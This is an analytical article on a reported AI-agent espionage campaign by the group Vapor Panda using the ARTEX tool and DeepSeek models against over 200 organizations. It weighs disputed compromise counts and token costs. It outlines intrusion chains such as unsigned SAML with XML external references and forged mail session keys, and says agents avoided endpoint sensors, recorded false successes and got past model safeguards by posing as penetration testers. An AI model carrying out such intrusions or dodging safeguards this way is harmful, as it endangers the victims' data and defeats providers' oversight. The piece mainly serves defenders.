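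Records from telecommunications companies can also help an intruder track people, because they show who called whom, when, and roughly where each phone was. Encryption hides what people say on a call, but the network still has much of this information. A telecommunications company is also connected to thousands of other organizations, so an intruder might use it to reach some of them.

The group's interest in one European government is unusually broad, covering its president, its prime minister and at least five other areas of government. Offices like these constantly share documents. A paper on sanctions, for example, might go to the foreign, finance and justice ministries before it reaches the prime minister, and an attacker who gets into any one of them can read it. With a team of agents, trying all of them takes little more effort than trying one. The defense is to apply the same minimum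 standards to every office that receives sensitive papers, even if its own work seems minor. Greece took a step in this direction when its prime minister asked for a list naming the person responsible for defending each critical state body, according to ProtoThema.

The targeting of the 19 American organizations looks more like a search for openings. Few intelligence questions would require data from drug makers, nuclear organizations and financial firms at once, although pharmaceutical formulas, chip designs and weapons research are all valuable to a competitor. Yet Bot Mutiny reports that the operator put all 19 into a single engagement. A plausible explanation is that someone listed desirable American targets and let the agents find out which were vulnerable, planning to decide later what to steal. That would fit the group's long-standing task of gaining and keeping access.

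The published October list includes governments and think tanks, which were already among the group's main targets. Chip companies, arms makers, drug makers and financial firms are new. Telecommunications is also new, unless Trend Micro's Earth Estries is the same group. The list doesn't include mining and oil companies, which CrowdStrike had counted among the main targets, and the only energy organizations on it are nuclear.

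Zorz writes that the target list has grown along with the tool. Some of that growth may come from a change in the evidence. CrowdStrike probably knew the group's earlier targets mostly from intrusions that it or its customers had detected, which would leave out many failed attempts. In October it also had the attackers' own target files, which don't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. If the group had left a server open in 2023, some of the sectors that now look new might have appeared then too. The change in evidence is a weaker explanation for the number of organizations the group attacked in 11 days.

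## What the agents did and what the human operator did

Vapor Panda left most of the individual steps to the agents. A person typing commands by hand could hardly have attacked 200 organizations in 11 days. The recovered transcripts label the operator's messages as human instructions, so CrowdStrike could separate them from the agents' output and see roughly who did what.

In Zorz's summary, a human picks the targets and sets the goals, and a language model decides which commands to run. The transcripts show the operator doing somewhat more than that.

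### Short orders and long searches

The operator stepped in at decision points and gave the agents instructions in Chinese. For example, according to The Hacker News, the operator told them to write web shells, extract the passwords of domain administrators, and list which machines had endpoint sensors. A web shell is a small program left on a web server that lets an attacker run commands there through what look like ordinary page requests.

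Each of these orders takes a few seconds to type and can start hours of work. The operator gave them when the agents had several options. For example, an agent that has just entered the fisheries ministry's network could keep mapping it, look for documents or try to gain administrator access. The best choice depends on what the attacker wants, which the agent can't learn from the ministry's servers. The operator also had things the agents couldn't have found quickly, such as keys stolen years earlier. The BLOODALCHEMY backdoor must have come from the group, since ARTEX doesn't include a backdoor.

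The agents did the exploring. They listed machines and accounts, tried ways in, and switched to another route when one failed. The low-skilled criminal in AWS's firewall case moved on to an easier victim after a failure, but Vapor Panda's agents could look for another weakness in the same organization, so closing one route helped a defender less. The agents also checked for endpoint sensors and favored machines without them.

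The agents worked on several organizations at once, and the operator stepped in only to steer them. A person running a slow scan at one ministry has to wait for it, or switch to another job and later remember where the first one stood. The agents' records preserved what they had found in each intrusion, so the work could wait for hours without anyone relying on memory.

The transcripts still leave out some human work. They would not show an operator testing a stolen key by hand before giving it to an agent, or discussing with colleagues which ministry to try next. CrowdStrike has also published only a few of the instructions, presumably the most interesting ones.

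### The pharmaceutical company

CrowdStrike described three of the intrusions in some detail. In one, at a pharmaceutical company, the agents combined two flaws in login handling and then used an account that had far too many permissions.

An application at this company processed an unsigned SAML statement. Employees of a large company often log in once, at a central login service, which then sends each application a statement of who they are, commonly in the SAML format. The service signs these statements digitally, and an application should reject any without a valid signature, because anyone could have written it.

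The other flaw was in how the application read XML, the text format in which SAML statements are written. An XML document can refer to material stored at another address, and a carelessly configured program will fetch it. The agents used this to make the company's server, which was inside the cloud, contact the cloud provider's metadata service. That service answers only requests from inside the cloud, and it gives programs on a cloud machine temporary credentials and information about the machine. Claude had found a similar flaw for GTG-1002 a year earlier.

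The agents then obtained a role that could send administration commands to thousands of the company's cloud machines. From there they worked their way up to an enterprise administrator's account, which normally controls all of a company's Windows domains.

Nobody seems to have given the agents anything decisive in this case. Neither Zorz nor The Hacker News mentions stolen material, and Zorz writes that the agent itself paired the two flaws. Standard testing tools can find each flaw separately, but recognizing that one makes the other useful takes more understanding, which a language model can supply.

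Several ordinary measures would probably have broken the chain. The company could have configured the application to reject unsigned statements, switched off outside references in XML, or required the newer version of the metadata service, which adds a step that a server tricked in this way usually can't perform. Trent lists signature checks, the newer metadata service and narrower cloud roles among CrowdStrike's recommendations. A narrower role might have limited the agents to one machine instead of thousands, though it would not have kept them out.

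### The production container environment

Another victim, whose name and industry The Hacker News does not give, ran its programs in containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs, so that many programs can run on one machine without interfering with each other. The victim's orchestration service, which starts, stops and moves the containers, accepted commands without requiring a login.

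The attackers placed web shells and used the orchestration service to get root access (full control) in the production environment, the live systems that the organization depends on. An agent that misread an error message there could have accidentally shut down a service, which would have harmed the victim and revealed the intrusion.

The attackers then exploited two weaknesses in the Windows network to gain more access. They used an account they controlled to read passwords stored by LAPS, a Microsoft tool that gives every computer a different local administrator password and changes it regularly. LAPS is meant to stop attackers from using one stolen password on many computers. They also misused delegation, a feature that lets a service act on behalf of a user, to impersonate a privileged account.

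The orchestration service had no login, so nobody had to supply a key or password for the decisive step. The operator ordered web shells and this intrusion included them, so a human instruction may have started the chain of actions. But the published accounts don't connect that order to this intrusion, and the agents may have chosen the decisive step themselves.

Requiring a login for the orchestration service would have closed the main route. Organizations often leave internal services open because they assume only colleagues can reach them, but an attacker who controls any machine on the same network can reach them too. For the later steps, administrators can limit who may read the stored passwords and mark privileged accounts so that no service can act on their behalf, and none of these measures requires a new product.

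### The Greek government entity

The intrusion at the Greek government entity depended far more on the operator. The operator gave the agent a 2022 directory export containing authentication keys from the entity's mail server, and CrowdStrike thinks nobody had changed the keys since.

Such keys can be more useful to an attacker than passwords. When a diplomat logs in to read mail, the server checks the password and gives the browser a temporary pass, so the diplomat doesn't have to log in again for every message. The server uses a secret key to mark the pass as genuine. Anyone with that key can make a pass for any user, and the server will accept it. The agent made a pass for an administrator and used it to read mailboxes.

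The agent then found the entity's VPN settings in a message that a user had sent. Staff use the VPN, an encrypted connection, to reach the internal network from outside. The agent entered the internal network using these settings and the VPN key that the operator said came from the May 2024 email leak.

In Baros's account of how this case began, the agents got hold of the old keys themselves. But Zorz quotes CrowdStrike as writing that "the operator supplied the agent with a 2022 directory export", and The Hacker News also says the agent was given the keys. CrowdStrike's version is more reliable because it had the transcripts. Baros's wording credits the AI with the most important human contribution in the published cases.

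The agent still contributed substantially. It used the keys, read the mail and picked out a message with VPN settings. The mail was presumably in Greek, which a language model can read with little difficulty. A Chinese-speaking operator would have had to search it slowly with a translation program.

Regularly replacing the server's keys would have made the 2022 export useless. Baros advises readers to change old credentials and turn on a second login factor. Changing old credentials fits this case well, but a second factor would have done nothing against the forged pass, because servers check it at login and the agent never logged in. It might have helped at the VPN if the entity had required a hardware key in addition to the leaked key. Staff should also not send VPN settings by email, and an organization that learns of a leak should cancel every key in it.

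### Familiar techniques

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that such attacks use known techniques and that only their speed and scale are unfamiliar. The three intrusions support him. Testers had known for years about unsigned login statements, open orchestration services and keys that nobody replaces, and each weakness has a standard fix.

The combinations are a little more impressive than the parts, but an experienced tester would probably have found the chain used at the pharmaceutical company in a few days. Few organizations attract that much expert attention, and many with such mistakes have been safe mainly for that reason. An attacker who can give every target this much attention removes that protection without inventing anything.

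A September case shows that agents can also exploit previously unknown flaws, which patching can't prevent. Baros reports an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group of volunteers who warn organizations about security flaws. An agent described as autonomous combined two previously unknown flaws and went from first access to administrator rights in 12 minutes. Vapor Panda may not have needed such flaws in the cases CrowdStrike described, since known ones were enough.

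### From 40 commands an hour to 1,500

CrowdStrike has spent 15 years tracking attackers who work by hand. According to Kapko, these attackers typically entered up to 40 commands an hour. Meyers said the rate with ARTEX could exceed 1,500, which is about 37 times as high. Both numbers come from the high end of their range, so the ratio may not hold for an average hour.

Kapko also reports requests as often as every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, which is about a quarter of 1,500. The two figures are consistent if the agents ran roughly four commands per request, or if about four agents each sent a request every ten seconds. It is not clear whether the 1,500 commands came from one intrusion or from everything the controller was doing at the time. If they were spread over ten simultaneous intrusions, each victim would have faced 150 an hour, less than four times the human rate.

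A count of commands measures activity. When the hourly count is high, a person is probably not typing the commands, and an operator can't supervise them closely. At 1,500 an hour, a new command appears every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read each one along with its result, so the operator can't have approved commands individually.

The number of commands is a poor measure of an attack's progress because people and agents divide their work into commands differently. An experienced attacker might search 500 folders with one command, while an agent might open them one at a time and add 500 to the count. Failed and repeated commands count as much as successful ones. A command that starts a password-spraying program counts once, even if the program then makes thousands of attempts. So an attack with 37 times as many commands does not necessarily yield 37 times as much stolen data,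 and it could in principle yield less.

The time an attacker needs to reach a particular goal would be a better measure. In the Dutch case, a person working at 40 commands an hour could have run eight commands in the 12 minutes, and few people could get from a first foothold to administrator rights in eight commands. CrowdStrike's published account of Vapor Panda does not give these times for the three intrusions, so it is impossible to say how much faster the agents were than the group's own staff would have been.

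An attacker's speed matters most when defenders rely on a person to respond to alerts. If an alert at the fisheries ministry goes unread for 30 minutes, a human attacker could run at most about 20 commands in that time, while agents working at the full rate could run 750. Even if nine in ten of the agents' commands were useless, the other 75 would take a human attacker almost two hours.

### 1.4 billion tokens for one intrusion

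CrowdStrike found that the planner agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion, equivalent to roughly a billion words of ordinary English. The agents read the same material repeatedly, so the victim's servers did not need to hold that much text.

ARTEX has to resend a planner's record with every request because the model retains nothing between requests. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and nobody shortens the record, a planner will have processed about 500 million tokens by its thousandth step. The record would then be a million tokens long, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed in September as the most its V4 models could handle at once. Three such planners would have processed about 1.5 billion tokens over 3,000 steps.

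If the records were shorter, at 100,000 tokens per request, the same total would take 14,000 requests, or about 39 hours at one every ten seconds. We therefore can't tell from the token count whether the planners made 3,000 decisions or several times that. The count does show that the intrusion was long and that the planning took more than a single prompt at the start.

The cost is easier to estimate. DeepSeek, whose models did most of the work in the campaign, charges by the million input tokens, so the planners' bill would be 1,400 times the listed price, which had fallen shortly before the campaign. In early September, DeepSeek charged up to $0.44 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model and $1.32 for the larger V4 Pro. On September 10, DeepSeek (2026) announced that a cheaper model, V4.1 Flash, was replacing V4 Flash and would also answer requests for V4 Pro from September 14. On October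 19, two days after the campaign began, Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company that sells access to such models, gave the new prices for V4.1 Flash as $0.15 per million input tokens off-peak and $0.30 at peak hours.

The provider charges much less for input text when a new request begins with the same text as a recent one, because it can cache and reuse part of its earlier computation. Cached input cost $0.003 per million tokens off-peak and $0.006 at peak. This greatly reduces the cost of running an agent that keeps resending a growing record. In the earlier example of 100 steps with 1,000 new tokens each, the model reads about five million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new, so 98 percent could be cached.

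| Share of the 1.4 billion tokens that is cached | Cost off-peak | Cost at peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | $210 | $420 |
| 98 percent | about $8 | about $17 |
| All | $4.20 | $8.40 |

The true figure probably lies between the first two rows. Planners reread the shared graph, which changes whenever a worker adds something, and text after a change generally can't be cached. The table also leaves out the workers' tokens and everything the models wrote. Output cost $0.60 per million tokens off-peak, so if the planners wrote one token for every hundred they read, that would add $8.40. The estimate assumes that the planners ran entirely on V4.1 Flash and that the group paid DeepSeek directly. The group used a second commercial model for part of the work, through a subscription.

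DeepSeek's peak hours were 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. on weekdays, China time. If those hours still applied in October, only 49 of the campaign's 264 hours fell within them. An operator could give instructions during the day and let the agents continue overnight at half price.

If all 200 intrusions had used as many planning tokens as this one, the input would have cost about $42,000 at off-peak prices without caching, or $840 with everything cached. Both figures are probably too high for the planners, because CrowdStrike likely chose a striking example and some organizations faced little more than password guessing. CrowdStrike concluded only that token consumption across the whole operation must have been "far higher" than in this one intrusion. A state-linked group could easily afford either sum. Language models used to be expensive enough that an attacker might have reserved them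 for the best targets, but at these prices there is little reason to do so.

Trent suggests that defenders treat unusually heavy use of a language model as a warning sign. That could work for the provider, or for a company whose own account an attacker is misusing. It would not have helped Vapor Panda's victims, because the traffic between the group's controller and the model providers never crossed the victims' networks.

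### How far the agents worked alone

This evidence could mean that a small team with the same skills as before used ARTEX to reach many more organizations, or that the agents ran the campaign almost by themselves, with a person occasionally checking on them.

CrowdStrike prefers the first, because it sees ARTEX as a way to expand the group's existing work. The Greek case fits this, since the agent could not have got in without the operator's keys. Trent also sees deliberate steering and expert knowledge in the instructions. Asking for the domain administrators' passwords at the right moment is what a trained attacker would do.

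Officials in Athens seem to lean toward the second reading. Government sources told ProtoThema of a pattern of "machines that attack", and the newspaper wrote that such attacks no longer need armies of hackers who spend weeks looking for a weakness. That describes the searching accurately but leaves out the person who supplied the keys, which were what mattered in the Greek entity's case. Bletsas, the Greek cybersecurity chief, came closer to the transcripts because he was counting people when he said that there are now 100 or more capable hackers where there used to be ten.

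The agents probably worked more independently than the published instructions suggest. A single operator working ten hours a day for 11 days would have had 33 minutes for each of 200 organizations, including the time needed to choose them and read the results. A team of six would have had a little over three hours for each. Either would be enough time to make a few decisions per target, but not to guide an intrusion step by step. The operator also can't have divided this time evenly. A foreign ministry with promising stolen keys would have deserved a whole afternoon, leaving only minutes for many of the others.

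Both readings could therefore be right about different targets. The three cases CrowdStrike describes in detail are successful intrusions into valuable networks, where an operator would pay attention and step in. When the agents tried an organization's login page for an hour and gave up, the operator may have given no instructions after the first. Of the three detailed cases, only the Greek intrusion clearly depended on something a person supplied. At the pharmaceutical company and in the container environment, the agents seem to have needed a goal and some steering.

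On balance, "small team" better describes the campaign as a whole, because people chose the targets, decided what counted as success and supplied the stolen material. They did not type the commands themselves, however. In the Mexican break-in of early 2026, each of the attacker's prompts produced about five commands. At that ratio, 1,500 commands an hour would have required 300 prompts, or one every 12 seconds. Vapor Panda's operator must have gotten far more work out of each instruction, though CrowdStrike has not published the number of instructions.

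## Nine confirmed or about 140: how many organizations were compromised

CrowdStrike gave two very different figures for how many organizations the attackers got into. Its October 29 report confirmed post-exploitation activity at nine organizations and password spraying or credential scanning at at least 12 others, according to The Hacker News. The next day, Kapko of the news site CyberScoop reported that CrowdStrike had told the site that about 70 percent of the more than 200 targets, or about 140, were either confirmed compromises or cases where the evidence gave it moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

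| What CrowdStrike counted | Organizations | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | more than 200 | |
| Compromised, confirmed or with moderate confidence | about 140 | 70% |
| Post-exploitation activity confirmed | 9 | 4.5% |
| Password spraying or credential scanning | at least 12 | 6% |

The figure of 140 is approximate, because CrowdStrike reported "more than" 200 targets and "about" 70 percent. If there were 220 targets, 70 percent would be 154. Kapko attributes the 140 to CrowdStrike, but the percentage is the only company statement he reports, so he may have calculated the number himself.

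The nine organizations confirmed as compromised and the 12 targeted with password spraying make up about a tenth of the targets. Password spraying is only an attempt, so those 12 were not necessarily compromised. If the larger figure of about 140 is right, the attackers also got into roughly 120 to 130 of the nearly 180 other organizations.

### How both figures can be true

Suppose an agent finds a flaw in the fisheries ministry's permit portal and sends a harmless test command. The server replies with its own name, which shows that it ran the command. The agent records this and moves on to another target. Nobody installs a backdoor or opens a folder. An analyst who later reads the transcript would probably count the ministry as a moderate-confidence compromise, but not as one of the nine confirmed cases, in which the attackers went on to install BLOODALCHEMY.

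Many of the 140 may look like this. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that ARTEX makes it cheap to run a "mass-exploitation campaign" and leave web shells behind. He was describing what the tool allows, not reporting that this had happened at 130 organizations, but such a campaign would suit a group whose usual task is gaining access for later use. Owners of web servers can prevent most such cases by patching the servers and not letting them run files that visitors upload. Owners who patch late should also search for web shells.

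The larger figure can be right only if CrowdStrike could see inside very few of the targets. If it had a good view of 13 organizations and found intruders in nine, the success rate would be 69 percent, close to the 70 percent that the larger figure implies. If it had a good view of 100, it should have confirmed about 70 cases, and nine would be hard to explain. The most useful missing number is therefore how many of the 200 had CrowdStrike's sensors on their important machines before October 17. Even that number would need careful interpretation, since the agents avoided machines with sensors and organizations that buy them may be better defended in other ways.

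A success rate of 70 percent would also be unusually high. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions among GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets, and Microsoft said most of Storm-0940's targeting failed. The French-speaking operator whom Cisco Talos described apparently stole data from fewer than 1 percent of the machines on the target list.

Vapor Panda may have had an advantage that those attackers lacked. It has been collecting access since 2021, and in the Greek case the operator already had keys. The group may also have scanned many more organizations first and given the agents only those with a visible weakness. If it scanned 2,000 organizations and found a weakness in 200, 140 compromises would be 70 percent of the organizations given to the agents but only 7 percent of those scanned. CrowdStrike would have reported the 70 percent if it counted as targets only the organizations that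 the agents attacked.

### What "moderate confidence" means

Security companies borrowed their confidence levels from government intelligence agencies. In published American intelligence estimates, high confidence generally means a judgement is based on good information, often from several sources, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence usually means the information is fragmentary or analysts doubt its source.

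American agencies distinguish these confidence levels from words such as "likely", which describe the chance that something is true. An analyst could write that the attackers very likely got into the fisheries ministry, and add that she has moderate confidence in that judgement because it relies on a single log.

People can also agree on a conclusion and differ in their confidence. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged that the Russian government had wanted to help Donald Trump win the previous year's election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, while the NSA had only moderate confidence.

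CrowdStrike's 70 percent is the share of targets it assesses as compromised. The company has not said how likely it is that each of those compromises is real. If the nine are the only confirmed cases, the other 131 are moderate-confidence judgements.

| Share of the 131 that were real compromises | Total with the nine confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| All | 140 |
| 90 percent | about 127 |
| 70 percent | about 101 |
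| 50 percent | about 75 |
| None | 9 |

The nine may not be the only confirmed cases, because an analyst can confirm a break-in without seeing what the attacker did next. CrowdStrike has not said how many of the 140 are confirmed and how many are probable. The larger figure would be much better supported if 100 were confirmed and 40 probable than if only nine were confirmed.

The table is also based on the assumption that each case is a separate judgement and that errors are spread evenly. If most of the 131 come from the same controller's records, the errors may have a common cause. An agent that misreads one kind of server reply as success would misread it at every organization that runs the same software, so correcting a single mistake could remove 50 cases from the count.

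### False successes in an attacker's records

Anthropic found Claude reporting passwords that did not work, and Vapor Panda's agents could have made similar mistakes. Some websites return a normal page even for addresses that don't exist. An agent that tries to upload a web shell to such a site and then checks for the file will get a normal page, and may record a success even if the upload failed.

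Some organizations deliberately mislead attackers with honeypots, decoy machines that are meant to be attacked and may accept any password. An agent that logs in to one has really logged in, but it has reached nothing of value and has revealed its presence to the defenders.

An agent can also break into the wrong organization. The address of an old ministry website may now belong to the hosting company, or to a contractor who built the site and never took it down. The intrusion would be real, but the list would name the ministry instead of the hosting company or contractor.

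ARTEX can verify and retest what its agents find, which should remove some of these errors. CrowdStrike's analysts could remove more if the transcripts preserved the servers' replies, because they could judge each success themselves instead of relying on the agent's summary. But the company published its report two days after the 11-day window ended, and checking each of the 140 intrusions with organizations that mostly weren't expecting to be contacted would normally take much longer. Moderate confidence is a reasonable label for this evidence.

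### Intrusions that sensors miss

The confirmed count of nine is probably too low, because CrowdStrike has little visibility into organizations that are not its customers, and the agents avoided its sensors even at one customer.

Some intrusions leave little for an endpoint sensor to detect. At the Greek government entity, the mail server accepted the agent's forged credential, so no malicious program had to run on it. Mail administrators have a better chance of noticing such an intrusion if they log who opens each mailbox and set an alert for any account that opens many.

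CrowdStrike would usually need the victim's cooperation to confirm a compromise on a network where it has no sensors. A company it has never dealt with may mistake its warning for a sales call. A foreign ministry may investigate, find the intruder and tell nobody outside the government. Either organization would remain in the moderate-confidence category, even if its own staff were certain of the break-in.

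It is hard to imagine CrowdStrike being wrong about BLOODALCHEMY at most of the nine, but nine is a poor estimate of the total.

### How the figures traveled

News sites that worked from the written report mostly distinguished between the figures. The Hacker News used "target" in its headline and gave the nine confirmed cases in its summary. KIberblick listed the 200, the nine and the 12 separately. Red Code, which sells penetration tests, sensibly added "at least" in *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026), reporting "at least nine confirmed compromises".

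CyberScoop's headline has the group using the tool "to compromise 140 sensitive targets in 11 days". Kapko's article gives the figure as "about" 140 in its first paragraph and includes the moderate-confidence condition in its third. Someone who reads only the headline would take all 140 compromises as confirmed, when some are only probable. People outside CrowdStrike also cannot check whether all 140 targets are "sensitive", because the published descriptions cover only about 50 of them, and those are the notable ones.

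Other outlets reported that all of the targets had been compromised. The Thai outlet Bangkokbiznews referred to attacks on 200 organizations in the headline of *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026), but wrote in the summary that the hackers broke into the systems of more than 200. A month later the Greek site Madata wrote that the group had reportedly breached about 200 state organizations. Calling them all state organizations was a second error, because the targets included drug makers, chip companies and telecommunications providers.

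Some of this comes from the word "attack", which covers both a failed password guess and the theft of a ministry's mail. Trent's title refers to "parallel agent intrusions against 200+ organizations", which a security specialist may read as attempts and most other people will read as break-ins. The count of 2,250 tenants in the ConnectWise case changed meaning in much the same way.

### Confirmation from outside CrowdStrike

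Greece is the only country whose officials have publicly confirmed an intrusion that looks like part of this campaign. One is Michalis Bletsas, the head of the cybersecurity authority. The other is Michalis Chrysochoidis, the minister for citizen protection, who confirmed a large-scale attack on the foreign and justice ministries, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Neither official is reported to have named Vapor Panda. Greek news reports differ on the outcome. The newspaper Ethnos wrote that the attackers had apparently gained access to Foreign Ministry email, while Rethemnos News called the incident an attempted attack.

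How much this adds to CrowdStrike's own evidence depends on how the Greek government learned of the breach. Parakalo's *Twee Griekse ministeries getroffen door cyberaanval* (2026), a Dutch-language blog post that links to the newspaper Kathimerini, says that a private security company found log files from both ministries online. If that company was CrowdStrike, as Greek media reported, the government can still confirm independently that someone was in its mail system by examining its own servers. But it may have relied on CrowdStrike to identify the attacker, in which case the attribution would still have only one source.

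Cretalive's *Η κινεζική ομάδα «Panda» πίσω από τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις στα υπουργεία Εξωτερικών* (2026) gives a different order of events, in which a foreign country first alerted a large cybersecurity company and Greece learned of the attacks as a result. If so, another government had noticed the intrusion, possibly from its own evidence. The two accounts could also describe different parts of the same chain of warnings. IANS still described the findings as preliminary on December 4.

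The Greek case does little to settle the dispute over the numbers. CrowdStrike had already described the Greek entity as a confirmed compromise, so Greece's statements probably support one of the nine confirmed cases. Only the Justice Ministry might be an additional victim. Parakalo mentioned log files from both ministries, which makes that somewhat more likely than it seemed from reports that mentioned only Foreign Ministry mailboxes. The public knows of hardly any of the moderate-confidence cases. One appears to be the third foreign ministry, which Bot Mutiny reports as "likely compromised".

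News reports up to December 4 name no victim outside Greece that has come forward, and they mention no other security company that has confirmed break-ins from this campaign. Microsoft, Wiz and Huntress described attacks by Storm-0940 or attackers resembling it, which CrowdStrike considers a separate campaign.

The other victims' silence is only weak evidence that there are few of them. Foreign ministries seldom disclose that someone has read their email, and a company that found a web shell on one server and deleted it may see no reason to report it. The first news of the attacks in Greece came a month after CrowdStrike's report. If 140 organizations were compromised, a few more should become known over the following year, and if none did, that would count against the larger figure.

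CrowdStrike does not seem to have revised either number. On November 2 its report still listed October 29 as its last update, and commentary in December still used the October count.

### CrowdStrike's commercial interest

CrowdStrike benefits from public concern about such attacks. Meyers told Kapko that organizations need "visibility into their endpoints, identities and cross-domain capabilities", which is roughly what the company sells. On October 30, the day after the report, CrowdStrike announced that it was extending its threat-hunting service to AI and Google Cloud, and published an article on a product that shows how AI agents act on a customer's machines. The detail that the operator told agents to avoid Falcon is probably true, but it is also good advertising for CrowdStrike.

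But CrowdStrike put the lower figure in its own report. If it had mainly wanted to frighten customers, it could have put 140 in the title. It also listed the organizations that the group had only sprayed or scanned separately from the confirmed cases, where a careless or dishonest company might have counted all 21 as victims. CrowdStrike has reasons to be restrained. Its customers have their own analysts, who could check its claims, and some of the nine may be paying CrowdStrike to keep intruders out, so a high number could make it look bad.

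The way CrowdStrike released the larger figure is harder to defend. It gave a news site a percentage that lends itself to a dramatic headline, but did not publish what counted as moderate confidence or how many cases fell into that category. A reporter may simply have asked how successful the campaign had been and received an honest estimate. The company could resolve most of the doubt by publishing the number of cases at each confidence level, without naming any organization.

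Bletsas, who sells no sensors, has publicly supported part of CrowdStrike's account, and nothing published so far contradicts it.

### Which wording the evidence supports

Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them and believes the attackers probably got into about 140 in all. Saying that they compromised 140 organizations leaves out that uncertainty, and saying that they compromised 200 is wrong because that figure refers to the organizations they targeted.

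The attackers probably compromised at least several dozen organizations. Saying they compromised only nine would be wrong, because it assumes they failed at every organization CrowdStrike could not investigate. Even if half of the moderate-confidence cases were mistakes, about 75 would remain, and only a large error shared across the transcripts would bring the total down to 20 or 30. The total could also be higher than 140, because the count covers only 11 days and one controller.

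## The language models behind the agents and what their providers could stop

Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny, and used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The Hacker News describes the second model as subscription-based, so whoever sold the group access could have cut it off. It is less clear whether anyone could have cut off the group's use of DeepSeek.

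### Which models attackers choose

Other attackers also usually choose DeepSeek. In its November notice, the FBI reports that Chinese models are the most common on attackers' ARTEX servers and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate. It attributes this to the models' balance of capabilities, their low cost, and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Guardrails, or safeguards, are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.

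The best evidence comes from ten ARTEX servers whose operators had left their entire databases open to the internet. The security company Check Point found the servers while researching *Inside ARTEX* (2026). The databases contained the operators' instructions and model settings. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's Flash models appeared most often and that American models appeared on three of the ten servers. Check Point saw safeguards interfere only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to Chinese models.

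The FBI's finding is probably not independent of Check Point's. The FBI cites two outside sources for it, and one of them is also its source for an attack on a service distributing iPhone apps, which Check Point also described. The sample is also small, at ten servers, and unusual, because the servers belong to people careless enough to expose a database. Most of these operators wanted money. Vapor Panda had different aims but chose the same supplier, which suggests that the reasons the FBI gives also apply to espionage.

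In one of Check Point's cases, an operator's agents processed 36 billion tokens in two weeks for roughly $700 to $1,500, according to Antipov (2026) in *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*.

The lack of refusals may have as much to do with ARTEX as with DeepSeek. ARTEX is a testing program, so its instructions to the model can easily present the work as a test, whoever is running it. American models have accepted the same explanation. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED article, describes four groups that carried out attacks between May and August, mostly using versions of Claude. All four got around the safeguards, often by claiming that they had permission to test the targets, and one compromised at least 15 organizations.

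### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes closed-weight models, which people can use only through interfaces the developer controls, from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is open-weight, but DeepSeek also sells access to models it runs on its own computers.

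If an attacker uses the model maker's own service, every request passes through the maker's computers. The company can block a request, look for patterns across thousands of them, and close the account. A request to list the accounts on a server looks like ordinary administration unless the user repeats it for 40 foreign ministries in a week. The company can also warn the victims, as Anthropic did in 2025.

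The attacker can open another account, and resellers make this easier. A September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI describes a gray market of "transfer stations", which pass requests on to American models while hiding the customer's identity and location. The advisory is about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and it focuses on AI companies rather than hackers. But a hacking group could presumably buy access from the same resellers, and a provider that checked its customers' identities would then see only the reseller's.

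Providers also handle so much text that an attack hardly affects the total. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that one version of V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. The 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planner agents processed in one intrusion would be 0.004 percent of that. A provider therefore has to examine the activity of individual accounts, which costs more and intrudes on honest customers.

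None of this works once an attacker has downloaded the weights. The maker has no account to close, cannot see the requests, and can no longer apply filters that ran on its own computers. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but a skilled user can train them away. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also says that no lab can enforce a guardrail after the download.

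The attacker then needs suitable hardware. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested V4 Pro on H200 and B200 processors in the cloud (CAISI, 2026). These data-center chips are expensive, but an attacker can avoid the expense by paying another company that runs the open-weight model for its customers. Unlike DeepSeek, that company could close the attacker's account.

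### How Vapor Panda reached DeepSeek

It is not publicly known which of these routes Vapor Panda used. Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings names DeepSeek but does not say where the model ran. CrowdStrike describes the models as "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM". "Commercial" may mean that the group paid for both, or only that companies make them.

A hosted service seems more likely, because it was cheap and needed no special hardware. One reason for doubt is that using it would have meant sending stolen passwords and the names of foreign ministries to an outside company. But a group with ties to the Chinese state might worry less about a Chinese provider than an American one.

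If the requests went through DeepSeek's own service, the company could have had better evidence about the campaign than CrowdStrike, which recovered only some of the transcripts. The requests would normally include the replies from the victims' servers. If DeepSeek kept those replies and was willing to examine them, they could show how many of the roughly 140 probable compromises were real.

Bot Mutiny includes no comment from DeepSeek on the campaign. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters in October about tests of its latest model, according to the report AsiaOne carried. In a separate dispute, the Chinese government objected on October 20 to a US ban on DeepSeek's products in federal civilian agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The ban came before CrowdStrike's report and does not stop outside attackers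 from using DeepSeek.

### Tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

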